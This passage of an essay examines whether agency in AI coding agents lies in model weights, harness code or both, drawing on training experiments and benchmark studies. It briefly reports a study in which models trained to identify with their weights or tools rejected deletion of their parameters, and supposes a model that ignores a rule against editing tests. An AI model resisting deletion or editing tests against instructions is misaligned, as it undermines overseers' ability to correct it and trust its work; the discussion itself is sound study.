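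The loop in Search-R1 contains nothing specific to the question being answered. Its code runs whatever search query the model writes and stops when the model writes an answer. Jin and colleagues used this loop on seven sets of questions.

If the harness treats good and bad search queries identically, it cannot explain why the model wrote a good one. This is better evidence for locating agency in the weights than the shortness of the harness's code, which proves little because a simple part, such as a fuse, can still be essential.

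### A disposition to act

An obvious objection is that weights do nothing by themselves.

The strongest form of the argument accepts that a model acts only when a loop runs it, but says that the weights carry a disposition to act, which any adequate loop brings out. Salt in a dry jar is soluble because of its structure, even though it dissolves only when put in water. Similarly, a model may be disposed to open the relevant file after a test fails, even when it isn't running.

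A loop can fairly be called adequate if it passes on the model's calls unchanged, returns the results in full and keeps calling the model until it finishes. The claim then predicts similar behaviour in all such loops. If "adequate" simply meant "good enough for the model to act well", the claim could never be wrong.

*The Cartesian Cut in Agentic AI* (2026), which compares language-model agents with brains, gives reasons on both sides. The same model can be reliable or surprisingly unstable depending on prompt format, how the harness stores its memory and when it stops. This suggests that the harness contributes substantially to the behaviour. But a poor harness can also hide an ability until a small fix reveals it, and such an ability seems very much like a disposition already in the weights.

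The philosopher David Chalmers has a different reason for denying that the model is the agent. In the abstract of a talk, *What We Talk to When We Talk to Language Models*, he argues that people talk to "quasi-agents", which are best understood as virtual entities tied to the memory thread of a conversation. Suppose the same weights serve two programmers at once, and one run is removing a feature that the other is trying to restore. If the weights are the agent, one agent is working against itself, so it seems more natural to count two agents.

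A defender of the weight-based view can accept that there are two agents and say that the weights explain how each selects its actions. This is weaker than the claim that the weights are the agent, but it is easier to defend, and most of the evidence below concerns it.

### Predicting both sides

Pre-training creates a more serious problem. It teaches a model to predict the next token in a huge collection of text by minimising

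L(θ) = −Σ log P(x_i | x_1, …, x_{i−1}; θ)

where x_i is the token at position i. The sum covers every token. In a saved terminal session, it covers the command `pytest -q` and the line "2 failed, 14 passed" in exactly the same way.

A model trained this way tends to write the observation as well as the action, as Llama 4 Scout did with the weather in London. Next-token prediction doesn't separate the agent from its environment. If the weights are the agent because they produce actions from observations, they should also be the environment for the same reason, since they can produce observations from actions.

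One reply is that people also imagine both sides of a conversation. Someone rehearsing a job interview can supply the interviewer's questions without becoming the interviewer. But people normally know which lines are their own, and a model trained only to predict text may not correctly distinguish its own lines from the other speaker's.

### Actions as evidence and actions as interventions

In a collection of bug-fixing records, most of the programmers might already have known where the bug was, even though the records don't include this. A programmer opening `search.py` first would then be good evidence that the bug is in that file, and a model that learns to predict the records would learn this connection.

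Suppose a model running as an agent has no information about where a bug is, and it happens to sample a call that opens `search.py`. The call is added to the context, where it looks the same as a call made by a programmer who knew where the bug was. The model then assigns a higher probability to the bug being in that file, although its own call provided no evidence of this.

Ortega and colleagues call this self-delusion. It arises when a hidden fact influenced the expert's actions and also affects the results. Let θ now stand for that hidden fact instead of the weights, a for the action and o for the observation. A model that treats its own action as evidence updates its belief by

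P(θ | a, o) ∝ P(θ) × P(a | θ) × P(o | θ, a)

The correct update treats the action as an intervention:

P(θ | do(a), o) ∝ P(θ) × P(o | θ, a)

The difference is P(a | θ), the probability that an expert who knew θ would have chosen that action. The calculation should include this term when an expert chose the action, but not when the model chose it without knowing θ. In that case, the model should learn about θ only from the action's effects.

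One example has five slot machines. The best pays out 75% of the time and the others 25%. An expert who knows which is best plays it 60% of the time and each of the others 10%. A model imitates the expert without knowing which machine is best, so it starts by giving each a 20% chance.

Suppose it plays machine 3. If it treats this choice as evidence, its belief that machine 3 is best becomes

(0.2 × 0.6) / (0.2 × 0.6 + 0.8 × 0.1) = 0.60

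Then the machine pays nothing, and the belief becomes

(0.6 × 0.25) / (0.6 × 0.25 + 0.4 × 0.75) = 0.33

If the model treats its choice as an intervention, the choice leaves the belief at 0.20, and the failure reduces it to

(0.2 × 0.25) / (0.2 × 0.25 + 0.8 × 0.75) = 0.077

| | Own action as evidence | Own action as intervention |
|---|---|---|
| Belief in machine 3 at the start | 20% | 20% |
| After choosing it | 60% | 20% |
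| After it pays nothing | 33% | 7.7% |
| Chance of choosing it again | 27% | 14% |

The deluded model has watched machine 3 fail and is now more likely to play it than it was at the start.

Ortega and colleagues published three 20-round runs for each method. Two of the three runs that treated actions as evidence settled on a wrong machine, and one of them played it in 19 of the 20 rounds. All three runs that treated actions as interventions were mostly playing the best machine by the end. ReAct's repetition of failed actions looks similar, but Yao and colleagues did not attribute it to treating actions as evidence.

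The effect is small when observations reveal the hidden fact. For example, if an error trace identifies the faulty line, there is little reason to infer the bug's location from which file the agent opened.

Identical words in the context need different treatment depending on who produced them, which matters for where agency lies. A plain sequence predictor treats them all alike, as symbols. Ortega and colleagues still call such a model an agent, so their result doesn't rule out locating agency in the weights. It does show that learning to predict an expert's record is not, in general, enough to act well in the expert's place.

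The proposed remedy is to let the model choose its own action during training and then have an expert reveal the right choice. Training penalises the model for giving the expert's choice a low probability, not for the action it took. This requires an expert who can respond to situations the model has created, so old recordings are generally not enough.

### Training inside the loop

Reinforcement learning with tools does not need such an expert. The model attempts a task in a working loop, a reward function scores the attempt, and training makes the choices in successful attempts more likely. Because the model's own choices now have consequences, a model that kept returning to a losing slot machine would receive less reward, and training would discourage the habit.

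Butlin (2022), in *Machine Learning, Functions and Goals*, gives this kind of training philosophical weight. He argues that systems trained by reinforcement learning are agents and that systems trained by supervised learning, which copies correct outputs, are not. Both learn to produce particular outputs in response to inputs. But reinforcement learning is also sensitive to what an output leads to, so it produces systems that exploit the effects of their outputs on their later inputs. (Kenton and colleagues, by contrast, generally deny agency to a policy once its weights are frozen.)

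In Search-R1, Jin and colleagues gave a reward when the final answer exactly matched the correct one. A finished attempt contained text from two sources, since the model had written the reasoning, queries and answer, while the search engine had supplied passages from Wikipedia. They therefore gave each token a mask value, I_t, of 1 if the model had generated it and 0 if the search engine had retrieved it. In simplified form, training maximises

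J(θ) = Σ I_t × g_t(θ) / Σ I_t

where θ is again the weights and g_t is the training signal at token t. The retrieved passages remain in the context and can influence what the model writes next, but training does not adjust the model's probability of writing the passages themselves.

Jin and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-7B with and without the mask. The average score over the seven question sets was 43.1% with it and 34.3% without. *ZeroSearch* (2025), which trains with a simulated search engine, reports a much smaller gap for Llama-3.2-3B, 36.1% with the mask and 34.5% without, and no difference on two of the seven sets. The mask seems to help, but how much depends on the set-up.

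Without a mask on retrieved text, training on an attempt that ends in the right answer makes every token in it more likely, including sentences from Wikipedia, so the model gets credit for choices it did not make. *R1-Searcher* (2025) masks retrieved documents because the model is "not intended to generate" them. *R-Search* (2025) also masks the documents, but trains on the evidence that the model writes out after reading them. The model produced that evidence, though the wording may be nearly the same as in the documents.

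Pre-training adjusts the weights to predict commands and their output alike, but masked reinforcement learning adjusts the weights only to produce the actions. This partly answers the objection from prediction.

The training software supplied the boundary by tracking which tokens came from outside, so we can't conclude that the weights found it themselves. Search-R1's published definition also leaves one case unsettled. When the model writes neither a query nor an answer, the code inserts "My action is not correct. Let me rethink." The model did not generate this first-person text and the search engine did not retrieve it, so someone has to decide which side of the boundary it belongs on.

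### Training on observations as well

Leaving tool output out of training may also have a drawback. In *Don't Mask the Environment*, Zhang, Makhija and colleagues (2026) examined the stage before reinforcement learning, when a model learns by imitating recorded runs. They used 50,000 terminal sessions generated by another model, in which about 45% of the tokens were observations. They trained one version of each model on the actions alone and another on both actions and observations. Both versions then went through the same reinforcement learning, without any observation loss.

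The table gives their results on the 89 tasks of Terminal-Bench 2.0, as the percentage solved on a single attempt and the percentage solved at least once in 16 attempts.

| Model | Imitated actions only: 1 attempt / 16 attempts | Imitated both: 1 attempt / 16 attempts |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B | 5.6 / 18.0 | 7.2 / 19.1 |
| Qwen3-8B | 12.3 / 23.6 | 11.0 / 27.0 |

The benefit is modest. With 16 attempts, the larger model solved 24 tasks instead of 21, but it did slightly worse with one attempt. The smaller model also improved on code-editing tasks unlike those in its training, scoring 13.9% instead of 9.7% with a single attempt.

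These results do not contradict the ones from Search-R1. Without masking, reinforcement learning reinforces retrieved text as if it were the model's own action whenever the answer is right. The observation loss here instead trains the model to predict the terminal's output, whether or not the task succeeds.

At the start of training, the weight changes that would improve the models' actions and those that would improve their predictions pointed in similar directions, with a cosine similarity of 0.83 (1 means the same direction and 0 means unrelated). Within 20 training steps, the similarity had fallen to about zero. Models trained only on actions predicted terminal output worse than they had before training. Acting and predicting the environment are therefore partly separable within the same weights, and training can improve one while making the other worse.

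In the experiment, imitating actions raised the 8-billion-parameter model's single-attempt score from 2.7% to 9.2%, and reinforcement learning then raised it to 12.3%. Most of the improvement came from imitation, a form of supervised learning, which on Butlin's view does not produce agents. This is awkward for his distinction, though he could reply that the starting model had probably already had some reinforcement learning, or that a better score is not the same as agency.

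Newer methods divide the two roles in different ways. *ObsSpec* (2026) trains two networks on the same recorded attempts. The policy learns from the rewards, and a separate world model learns from the observation tokens to predict what the environment will return. *Model What Matters* (2026) keeps a single network and trains it with both reinforcement learning and a loss on selected observations.

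Some observations are not worth learning. *Policy and World Modeling Co-Training for Language Agents* (2026) points out that tool output is full of identifiers, product names and random strings. Its training method gives less weight to improbable tokens and ignores those the model already predicts with confidence.

A network can therefore learn the role of the actor, the environment or both from the same transcript. Developers choose which roles it learns when they define the training loss, and the weights store what it learned.

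### Harness-Zero

If training can put the boundary between agent and environment into the weights, it may be able to put some of the harness there too. *Harness-Zero* (Ye, Lu and colleagues, 2026) tested this with Qwen3.5-9B, a small model, on three kinds of task: editing spreadsheets, using AppWorld's simulated apps, and working out which chemicals could react to form a given product.

They began with a minimal harness with a fixed prompt and one tool for running shell commands. For each kind of task, an automated process then built a specialised harness with extra tools, written advice, stored experience and code that checked or blocked certain actions. They wanted a model to have the benefit of the specialised harness while running in the minimal one.

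They could not simply train on recordings of the model in the specialised harness, because many of its actions would use tools that the minimal harness lacked. So they turned each specialised harness into guidance for a reviewer, GPT-5.6 Sol. For example, a rule that would have blocked a risky action became a warning to the reviewer. The small model proposed a response, and the reviewer passed it or made the smallest correction the guidance called for, using only actions available in the minimal harness. The minimal harness then ran the accepted response and returned the real result.

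The reviewer had no access to hidden solutions or to files that the small model had not opened, and its comments were not added to the small model's context. Ye and colleagues collected 1,269 runs in this way and trained the small model to reproduce the accepted responses. They then removed the reviewer and the specialised harness.

| Tasks | Original model, minimal harness (%) | Original model, specialised harness (%) | Trained model, minimal harness (%) |
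|---|---|---|---|
| Spreadsheets | 31.0 | 39.0 | 44.0 |
| AppWorld | 26.8 | 48.2 | 58.9 |
| Chemistry | 12.0 | 38.0 | 30.0 |
| Average | 23.3 | 41.7 | 44.3 |

The last column comes from a separately trained model for each kind of task. A single model trained on all three averaged 35.8%. The scores come from single runs on test sets of 100 spreadsheet tasks, 56 AppWorld scenarios and 100 chemistry tasks, so the average lead of 2.6 points over the specialised harness could be chance. The 21-point gain over the original model is much less likely to be chance. The trained models also needed 27% to 87% less input per task than the original model in its specialised harness.

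The chemistry controls suggest that the improvement came from the harness and not from the knowledge of GPT-5.6 Sol, which is far stronger than the small model. When the reviewer had guidance from the specialised harness, the trained model scored 30%. Without that guidance, it scored 11%, about the same as the original 12%. When the reviewer had the correct answers instead of the guidance, it scored 15%.

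Ye and colleagues also looked for 28 behaviours, such as reopening a saved workbook to check it. For each one, they chose tasks where the original model showed the behaviour in the specialised harness but not in the minimal one. On those tasks, the trained model without the specialised harness showed the behaviour 82.3% of the time on average. This figure probably overstates the effect of training slightly, because the original model might have shown some of the behaviours on a second try.

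In the most revealing control, Ye and colleagues recorded GPT-5.6 Sol solving chemistry problems in the specialised harness and trained the small model on the recordings. The small model's score in the minimal harness fell from 12% to 3%. It kept calling tools that harness didn't have, often until it ran out of turns. The weights had acquired a disposition to act, but only in a loop with those tools.

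That is a problem for the claim that any adequate loop will do, as is their finding that the original model averaged 23.3% in the minimal harness but only 15.9% in Claude Code. Ye and colleagues attribute the drop largely to the small model's difficulty with many tools and a longer context. They also cite a study by Le and colleagues (2026) in which changing the harness affected coding performance more than changing the training method did. The weights may carry a disposition to act well in loops like those used in training.

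### Whether a movable function has a location

Even if a check can be a rule in the harness and later a habit in the weights, there is a fact about which one performed it on a given occasion, just as there is a fact about whether an alarm clock or a neighbour woke someone on a particular morning. Concluding that the check never had a real location confuses a function with whatever performs it.

Experiments can usually locate agency in a particular system. If the model stops reopening its workbooks to check them when the specialised harness is removed, the harness caused that check. If the model still checks them, as it often did after training, the weights now produce the behaviour.

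The argument for the weights therefore depends on the system. It is strongest for the minimal harness, which works the same way for every task. The specialised harness contained rules about spreadsheets and chemical formulas, and it sometimes overrode what the model proposed. By the argument's own standard, code that rejects one action and requires another helps select actions.

Functions can also move out of the weights and into the harness. One task for SIA, which revises both its harness and its weights, was to choose among 191 criminal charges from a description of the facts. Hebbar and colleagues report that the harness updates added a conventional statistical classifier to the code, which raised accuracy by 36.5 points to 50.0%, and that weight updates then raised it to 70.1%. Code in the harness did part of the classification, so the harness was no longer just carrying out the model's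 choices.

Moving a function from the harness into the weights can make it less reliable. Code applies a rule whenever its condition holds, while a trained model only tends to follow it, which is not good enough for some purposes. In Harness-Zero, the trained chemistry model validated its final answer in 45 of 47 cases where the original had needed the specialised harness to do so, but the AppWorld model avoided repeating failed calls in only 22 of 31 cases.

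Other functions cannot move into the weights. *The Cartesian Cut in Agentic AI* stresses that training does not remove the boundary between a model and the software that runs it, because even a model trained by reinforcement learning acts by producing text that the software must execute. Ye and colleagues likewise say their method reduces what a harness must provide but does not make the harness unnecessary.

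## The case for locating agency in the harness code

Training can move some of a harness's checks into the weights, but it cannot make a model keep its own history or run its own commands. The argument for the harness starts from these remaining jobs:

1. An agent has to last as long as its task, keep its goal in that time and act on the world.
2. A single model call does none of this. It turns a context into text and stops.
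3. The harness stores the goal, the plan and the record of earlier steps. It also carries out the actions and starts each model call.
4. A stored sentence counts as a goal or a belief because of the role the code gives it.
5. So the agent is the harness, and the model is a component that the harness calls.

The first premise fits the definition of agency used so far, because revising actions in light of their results takes time.

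The second premise is true of a call but less clearly true of a model, because the weights outlast any run and lack only the record of that particular run. Perrier and Bennett (2025) argue in *Position* that language-model agents are not normal agents. They consider the objection that weights are a kind of memory, and answer that researchers can rarely find a given memory inside a network and that what a model recalls may be false. A simpler answer is that fixed weights cannot contain a test report that arrived a minute ago.

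The third premise gets some support from the fact that a run of a real coding agent often involves several models. Rombaut found that ten of the 13 agents in the source-code study can send different work to different models. Codex used four: one to write code, one to judge the risk of tool calls, and two to extract and merge memories from past sessions. Prometheus sends analysis and editing to a stronger model, and searching and test runs to a cheaper one. If the agent is the weights, several agents take turns on one bug, whereas on the harness view one agent consults several models, and a single task and body of code hold the work together.

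The fourth premise needs the most defence.

### How a sentence becomes a goal

Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini (2024), in *A Case for AI Consciousness*, give the fullest defence of locating agency in the harness code. This part of their account does not depend on their claims about consciousness. They describe language agents as systems that store their beliefs, desires, plans and observations as sentences in ordinary language. The code specifies how these sentences reach the model when the system decides what to do, and in their view this determines whether a sentence is a belief or a desire.

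The idea comes from theories of the human mind that separate what a thought is about from its functional role, meaning what causes the thought and what it leads to. For example, "I am on holiday next week" can be a belief, which leads someone to set an out-of-office reply, or a wish, which leads them to ask their manager for time off.

A coding agent's prompt might contain the sentence "All tests pass". If the harness places it under the heading "Goal", the model should keep editing until it is true, but if the heading is "Facts established so far", the model may stop at once.

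However, the heading works only because the model responds to it. Neither heading would work with a model that could not read English. Code can give a sentence a role more directly by acting on it, for instance by running every test listed under "Goal" and continuing the run until they all pass. The fourth premise is therefore more convincing for a harness that does this than for one that only pastes text under headings.

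Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini's main example is Smallville, a simulated town that Park and colleagues built in 2023 with GPT-3.5 as the model. Each resident has a memory stream, a text file that holds its backstory, observations and plans. The file soon grows too long for the context, so a retrieval function ranks its entries by

score = a × importance + b × recency + c × relevance

The model rates importance and relevance, while the code sets a, b and c and adds up the result. Periodically, the code also has the model generate and answer general questions about recent events, and it stores the answers in the same file. At the end of each day, the code prompts the model for the next day's plan.

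*AI Wellbeing* (Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini 2025) describes a resident whose backstory included the goal of planning a Valentine's Day party. The resident invited everyone in town, asked what activities they would like and worked their answers into the plan. The goal was a sentence in a file, and Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini are willing to call that sentence a desire because it led to all these actions.

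Suppose this resident is ordering a cake, and only the top-ranked memory fits in the context.

| Stored sentence | Importance | Recency | Relevance | Score if a = b = c = 1 | Score if b = 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| "Maria is allergic to nuts" | 0.8 | 0.2 | 0.9 | 1.9 | 2.3 |
| "The café was quiet today" | 0.2 | 0.9 | 0.4 | 1.5 | 3.3 |

With the first setting, the model receives the sentence about Maria and can avoid the walnut cake. With the second, the sentence is still in the file but has no effect on the order. The weights and the file are the same in both cases, so one number in the code determines whether the sentence works as a belief on this occasion.

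How far this supports locating agency in the harness depends on what a belief is. Representationalists hold that a belief is an inner representation that has a meaning and causes behaviour, and a sentence in a memory file fits that description well. Dispositionalists hold that to believe something is to tend to act as if it were true. Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini argue that language agents have beliefs on either theory. But a tendency to act belongs to whatever acts, which here includes the model, so dispositionalism gives less reason to place the belief in the harness.

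Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini attribute the beliefs and desires to the whole system, not to the harness alone. They compare the model to a cerebral cortex that does most of the cognitive work, but add that it would not matter if several models shared the processing or if hand-written algorithms did some of it. They also doubt that a bare model has stable enough desires to be an agent. These points count against treating any one model as the agent, but they don't show that the harness is an agent by itself.

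### Who chooses the next step

Storing a goal is different from choosing actions to reach it. Rombaut's April 2026 study shows that coding agents differ widely in who or what chooses those actions.

Rombaut began with 22 candidate agents and kept the 13 that were built for programming, had readable public code and differed enough in design. For each one, Rombaut chose a fixed version, traced its main loop through the code and tied every claim to a file and line number. AI coding assistants helped with the reading, and Rombaut checked their reports against the source. One person made all the classifications, so another reader might have made some of them differently. The study includes no performance tests, so it can show what picks each step in an agent but not whether the arrangement works well.

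Rombaut calls whoever or whatever decides the next step the loop driver, and considers this arguably the most fundamental difference between the designs.

| Loop driver | Agents | An example |
|---|---|---|
| User | Aider | The user chooses the files and runs the searches. The model has no tools and only writes edits. |
| Harness | Agentless, AutoCodeRover | Agentless runs ten stages in a fixed order, asking the model to narrow the search from files to functions to lines. |
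| Model | Codex, Gemini CLI, Cline, OpenCode, OpenHands, SWE-agent, mini-SWE-agent, Moatless Tools, DARS-Agent | In Codex, the model's tool call names the next file to read or command to run. |
| Harness and model | Prometheus | The model picks tools within a stage. Code picks the next stage, for example by checking whether an earlier one reproduced the bug. |

These labels describe the main loop and can hide smaller ones. After the model in Aider writes an edit, the code can run the tests and send any errors back to the model without user input.

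Moatless Tools is a more awkward case because it can run either as an ordinary loop or as a search through a tree of alternative steps. In the tree version, each step gets a score between −100 and 100, and the code passes the scores back up the branches. The model proposes every step, but the search code uses the scores to decide which branch to extend. Both versions use the same component to take a single step, so a developer can move part of the decision to the harness by changing a setting.

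### Scripts, pipelines and open loops

The case for locating agency in the harness looks strongest when the harness code determines every step. A fixed script of tool calls, like the one that failed the loop criterion, can run without a model.

But a script that ignores its test results hardly counts as an agent. Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini's *AI Wellbeing* suggests a further reason for doubt. It proposes that even a lifelike marionette has no beliefs or desires, because the puppeteer's thoughts about each movement explain that movement. The script's prepared edit is similar, since a programmer had that exact edit in mind.

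A better candidate is a program that tries different combinations of settings, uses each test report to choose the next combination, and stops when the tests pass. Its programmer may never have thought of the combination it finds. If a simple search program can be an agent, this one is an agent made entirely of ordinary code.

Agentless lies somewhere in between. The harness fixes the order of the stages, while the model identifies the suspicious files and writes the patches. By default, the model writes 20 candidate patches independently, and the harness picks one by majority vote. The harness therefore makes one real selection, but by counting votes rather than examining the bug.

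In Codex, the model picks the steps, and the harness would open the wrong file if the model specified it. The remaining argument for calling the harness the agent is that it keeps the record and carries out the calls. This is a much weaker basis, because an archive also keeps records and a printer also carries out instructions, and neither is usually considered an agent.

### Replacing the model with random text

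If the model in the run with two failing tests were replaced with a program that outputs random characters, and the harness, goal and files stayed the same, the harness would still store the goal and make its calls on time. But the run would almost certainly reach its budget with nothing done. If each character is equally likely to be any of the 95 on a standard keyboard, the program would produce even the nine characters of `pytest -q` only about once in 600 million billion (95⁹) attempts.

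The replacement could instead output random but valid tool calls. The harness would then open, edit and delete files, but a deletion would be just as likely to follow a passed test as a failed one, so observation sensitivity would be zero. The system would persist, remember and act, as the first premise requires, without pursuing the goal stored in its memory.

Someone who locates agency in the harness can reply that any system fails when noise replaces a vital part. A person whose brain produced random signals could not act either, but it doesn't follow that the person is only a brain. This reply is fair, because the experiment shows that persistence and storage are not enough for agency, but does not show that the model is an agent on its own.

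The result changes if the harness runs the tests after every edit and undoes any edit that leads to more failures. Even random edits then make gradual progress towards the goal. If one edit in a million fixes a test and each attempt takes ten seconds, the first fix will take about 116 days on average. This is too slow to be practical, but the harness code still keeps or discards edits according to their results. Replacing the model's output with random text is therefore a useful test of a particular harness, because any progress that remains cannot come from the weights.

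### Moving the loop to a server

Suppose a company moves a loop, unchanged, from the user's laptop to the model provider's server. The server sends each command to the laptop, where the project files are, and receives the output. The model gets the same contexts as before, and each next action has the same probability.

Harness code does the same job when it runs on another computer, but a programmer who sends one request and gets back a finished repair may think the model has learned to persist and act. Codex has already moved part of this work by having a service on OpenAI's server shorten long conversations.

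The location of the code therefore doesn't affect which part selects the actions, but it does expose an ambiguity in the second premise. "A single model call" has to mean one response from the model, because one request to a company's server may start a whole run.

Moving the loop can still matter, because it may change who can read the records, alter the code or stop the run. These are good reasons to care where a loop runs, but they concern control over the system rather than which part of it chooses.

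### Letting the model write the loop

Suppose a user asks a model to write the harness. The model produces a program that runs the tests, sends any failure report to a model, applies the edit that comes back and repeats. The program happens to match, character for character, one written by a human engineer. The two programs will behave in the same way, so authorship explains how the loop came to exist but makes no difference to what selects the steps during a run.

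The model could instead write a program that never calls a model, such as one that renames a variable in 4,000 files and restores any file whose tests then fail. Once the program starts, the code makes 4,000 small decisions, and the weights compute nothing. Someone who thinks the model is the agent can reasonably say that the plan came from the model and that the program carries it out, much as a solicitor carries out a will. But the code responds to each failed test, and it would do so even if the provider had switched the model off.

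In a third version, the model can edit the loop it is running in. A tool call can remove a limit or add a step, so the harness is no longer fixed. Codex allows a more limited form of this. Rombaut reports that Codex's model can start sub-agents, send them messages, wait for their results and close them. The model's output determines how many loops run and what they work on, while the code runs each loop and limits how deeply they can nest.

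### Small harnesses

One objection is that a very small harness can work well with a strong model. If mini-SWE-agent's 100 or so lines are enough, most of the skill must lie outside the harness.

The defender can reply that a few lines can still be essential, but this concedes that the harness does little of the choosing.

Counting a harness's lines of code also understates what ordinary software contributes. mini-SWE-agent's single tool gives the model a shell, which already has programs for reading, searching and editing files. Other harnesses supply these functions as separate tools. Nobody has proposed that the operating system is the agent, but a short harness may leave more of the work to it.

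### One harness, many characters

The same code runs every resident of Smallville, and the residents differ only in their backstories and memories. If that code were the agent, the party planner and all the guests would be a single agent, even when they disagreed.

*Agent Identity Evals* (2025) instead places identity in the text. It describes a language-model agent as typically consisting of a prompt that states what the agent is, with further context and a request for action.

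A defender of the harness can accept this by identifying the agent with a running harness and its stored records, not with the source code. Two copies of the same code with different records are then two agents. But a defender of the weights can say the same about one model in two runs with different contexts. Since agents can share both code and weights, only their records distinguish them. The harness keeps those records, which counts in its favour, but storing an agent's records is not enough to make the harness the agent.

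Records do not always show how many agents there are. Perrier and Bennett point out that two agents may use the same model with partly overlapping memory stores, and that one agent may switch stores partway through. It is then unclear whether there are two agents or two views of one system.

A model's own statement about what it is provides little evidence of which part of the system selects the actions, because training can easily change that statement. *The Role of Self-Concept In Language Models* (2026) trained versions of five models to identify with different things, including their weights, the current instance, or the weights together with tools, access and memory. The versions trained to include tools, access and memory rejected the deletion of their parameters in 19% to 70% of responses. In four of the five models, that version did so less often than the one trained to identify with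 its weights.

### Memory and instability

Perrier and Bennett mainly object that storing a goal in the harness doesn't make the system stick to it. They describe memory as "just another form of context". The model receives more text at each call, but its output can still contradict that text, because sampling is random and small changes in wording can have large effects.

Suppose a memory file says "Do not edit the tests", the harness includes the sentence in every context, and the model ignores it at 1% of steps. If the steps are independent, the chance of at least one violation in 100 steps is

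1 − 0.99¹⁰⁰ ≈ 0.63

Keeping the file more safely would not lower this figure.

Perrier and Bennett conclude that a harness can reduce the instability but not cure it. Their position paper has no measurements of its own, and their conclusion is too broad because code can enforce some rules completely. If the harness rejects every attempt to write to the test files, the system follows that rule whatever text the model produces. But no simple check can guarantee that the model will find the real cause of a bug.

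In a later paper, the same two researchers give the harness a larger part. Perrier and Bennett (2026), in *Time, Identity and Consciousness in Language Model Agents*, call the scaffold the level at which identity becomes enforceable. They distinguish between a rule that is merely stored and one that is active, meaning that it can affect the next model call. (Their formal definition counts an item as active if it is in the memory store, but their worked example requires the code to have retrieved it as well. The example fits their argument better.)

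They also show that a goal and a rule can each be active at some point without ever being active together. If ◇ means "at some step in this stretch of the run", then

◇(p ∧ q) implies ◇p ∧ ◇q

but the reverse does not hold. Suppose p is the goal "make searches faster" and q is the rule "never store users' queries". At one call, the context contains the goal, but the code has not retrieved the rule. The model decides to save past queries so that it can reuse the results. At the next call, the user asks about privacy. The code retrieves the rule, but by now it has trimmed the goal from the history. An examiner who asked about each at the right moment would get two correct answers, although the rule was absent when the model made the decision it was meant to govern.

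Perrier and Bennett propose two scores to measure this. The weak score is the share of stretches in which each item is active at some step, and the strong score is the share in which all the items are active at the same step. If an agent meets the first condition in all of ten stretches and the second in six, its weak score is 1.0 and its strong score is 0.6.

The harness caused the rule to be missing in this example, because its retrieval and trimming code determined what the model received. A better model could not have followed a rule that was not in its context. But including the rule would not have guaranteed that the model followed it, just as planting a solution in plain view did not guarantee that an agent would use it.

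## The case for the combination, and experiments that swap models and harnesses

In the privacy example, neither the weights nor the harness code alone explains the decision to save users' queries. People who locate agency in the combination think this is the normal case, and that only the model and harness together choose what the system does.

### A policy made of two parts

Let h be everything that has happened in a run so far, including the raw output of every command. The harness builds a context, C(h), from this history. The model gives a probability for each possible text y, and the harness turns the chosen text into an action in the world, R(y), such as running a command. (If the harness can't parse the text or refuses the call, R(y) is no action at all.) The probability of an action a is then

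π(a | h) = Σ P(y | C(h); θ), summed over every text y for which R(y) = a

The weights supply P, and the harness supplies C and R. Changing any of the three can change π, so neither the weights nor the harness has this policy by itself.

The survey *From Question Answering to Task Completion* (Guo, Hao and colleagues, 2026) defines an agent as a model paired with a harness, in which the model is necessary but not sufficient. Gertler and colleagues add that attributing an action to an agent requires first identifying the system that acted, which they take to be the model and harness together.

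This claim is stronger than saying that both parts affect performance. A noisy room can affect a chess player's results without being part of the player. And even if swapping one harness for another left the success rate unchanged, the system would still have no policy over actions in the world without a harness.

An opponent can reply that the words "in the world" assume the conclusion. The model has its own policy, which maps contexts to text, much as a crane operator has a policy for moving levers. Only the operator and crane together have a policy for moving steel, but most people would still call the operator the agent. The comparison is imperfect because an operator who leaves the crane still remembers the job and wants to finish it, whereas the model's weights contain neither the goal of a particular run nor any record of it.

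### Ten models, two harnesses, three kinds of task

If the policy depends on both the model and the harness, the effect of changing one may depend on the other. Researchers can test this by running several models in each of several harnesses.

*Beyond the Model* (Hu, Zhang and colleagues, September 2026) opens with two figures from the public SWE-bench Verified leaderboard. The best and worst harnesses running the same model were 19.4 percentage points apart, and the best and worst Claude models in the same harness were 22.8 points apart.

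Each figure is the gap between the top and bottom entries on a list, so it depends on which systems people happened to submit. Adding an old, weak Claude model would widen the second gap without changing how any of the systems work. The figures therefore don't show that harnesses matter almost as much as models.

Hu and colleagues' own experiment is more informative. They ran each of five Qwen and five DeepSeek models in both mini-SWE-agent and the much larger OpenCode, on three kinds of programming task. All the models ran at temperature zero with extended reasoning turned off.

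On 300 bugs from SWE-bench Pro, OpenCode's lead over mini-SWE-agent shrank from 6.00 percentage points (18 bugs) with the weakest Qwen model to 2.67 (eight bugs) with the strongest. Among the DeepSeek models, OpenCode helped DeepSeek-R1 only a little and the models in the middle of the series more. It made almost no difference to DeepSeek-V4-Pro, which scored 34.3% in OpenCode and 33.7% in mini-SWE-agent, a gap of two bugs. Hu and colleagues suggest that a weak model can't make use of a complex harness and a strong one can often do without it.

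The other two benchmarks showed nearly the opposite, with only the more capable models gaining reliably from OpenCode. In ProgramBench, the agent has to rebuild a whole program from scratch, with a finished copy to run for comparison, and in GitTaskBench it does varied jobs that involve existing code repositories. Bug repair follows a fairly fixed routine with small edits, and developers may have trained recent models on it heavily, so the harness may have less to add.

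To find out which parts of a harness help, Hu and colleagues also added components to mini-SWE-agent one at a time. With Qwen3.7-Max on ProgramBench, separate file-handling tools raised the score by 4.57 points, and helper agents with narrow jobs raised it by 5.91. Code that shortens the history lowered the score by 4.86 points, probably because it removed requirements that the model needed later.

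The agents also behaved differently across the runs. In one task, the agent in mini-SWE-agent tried out the finished program 133 times and passed 25% of the tests. With all the new components, it tried the program 43 times and passed 68%. In another task, the components raised the number of trials from three to 45, and the score rose again. These counts are closer to evidence about the policy than success rates are, because they show that the harness changed which actions the system took.

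### When the better model depends on the harness

*Finding the Right Fit* (Li, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) tested newer models in 66 combinations of model, harness and benchmark. The table shows how many tasks two of the models solved in each of four harnesses, out of 63 hard command-line tasks from Terminal-Bench 4.

| Harness | Claude Opus 5 | GPT-6 Astra | Claude's lead (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
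| OpenHands | 36 | 31 | +7.9 |
| openJiuwen | 26 | 34 | −12.7 |
| DeepSeek Harness | 22 | 33 | −17.5 |
| PI | 19 | 38 | −30.2 |

Claude came out ahead in OpenHands but far behind in PI, so which model looks better depends on the harness used to test them.

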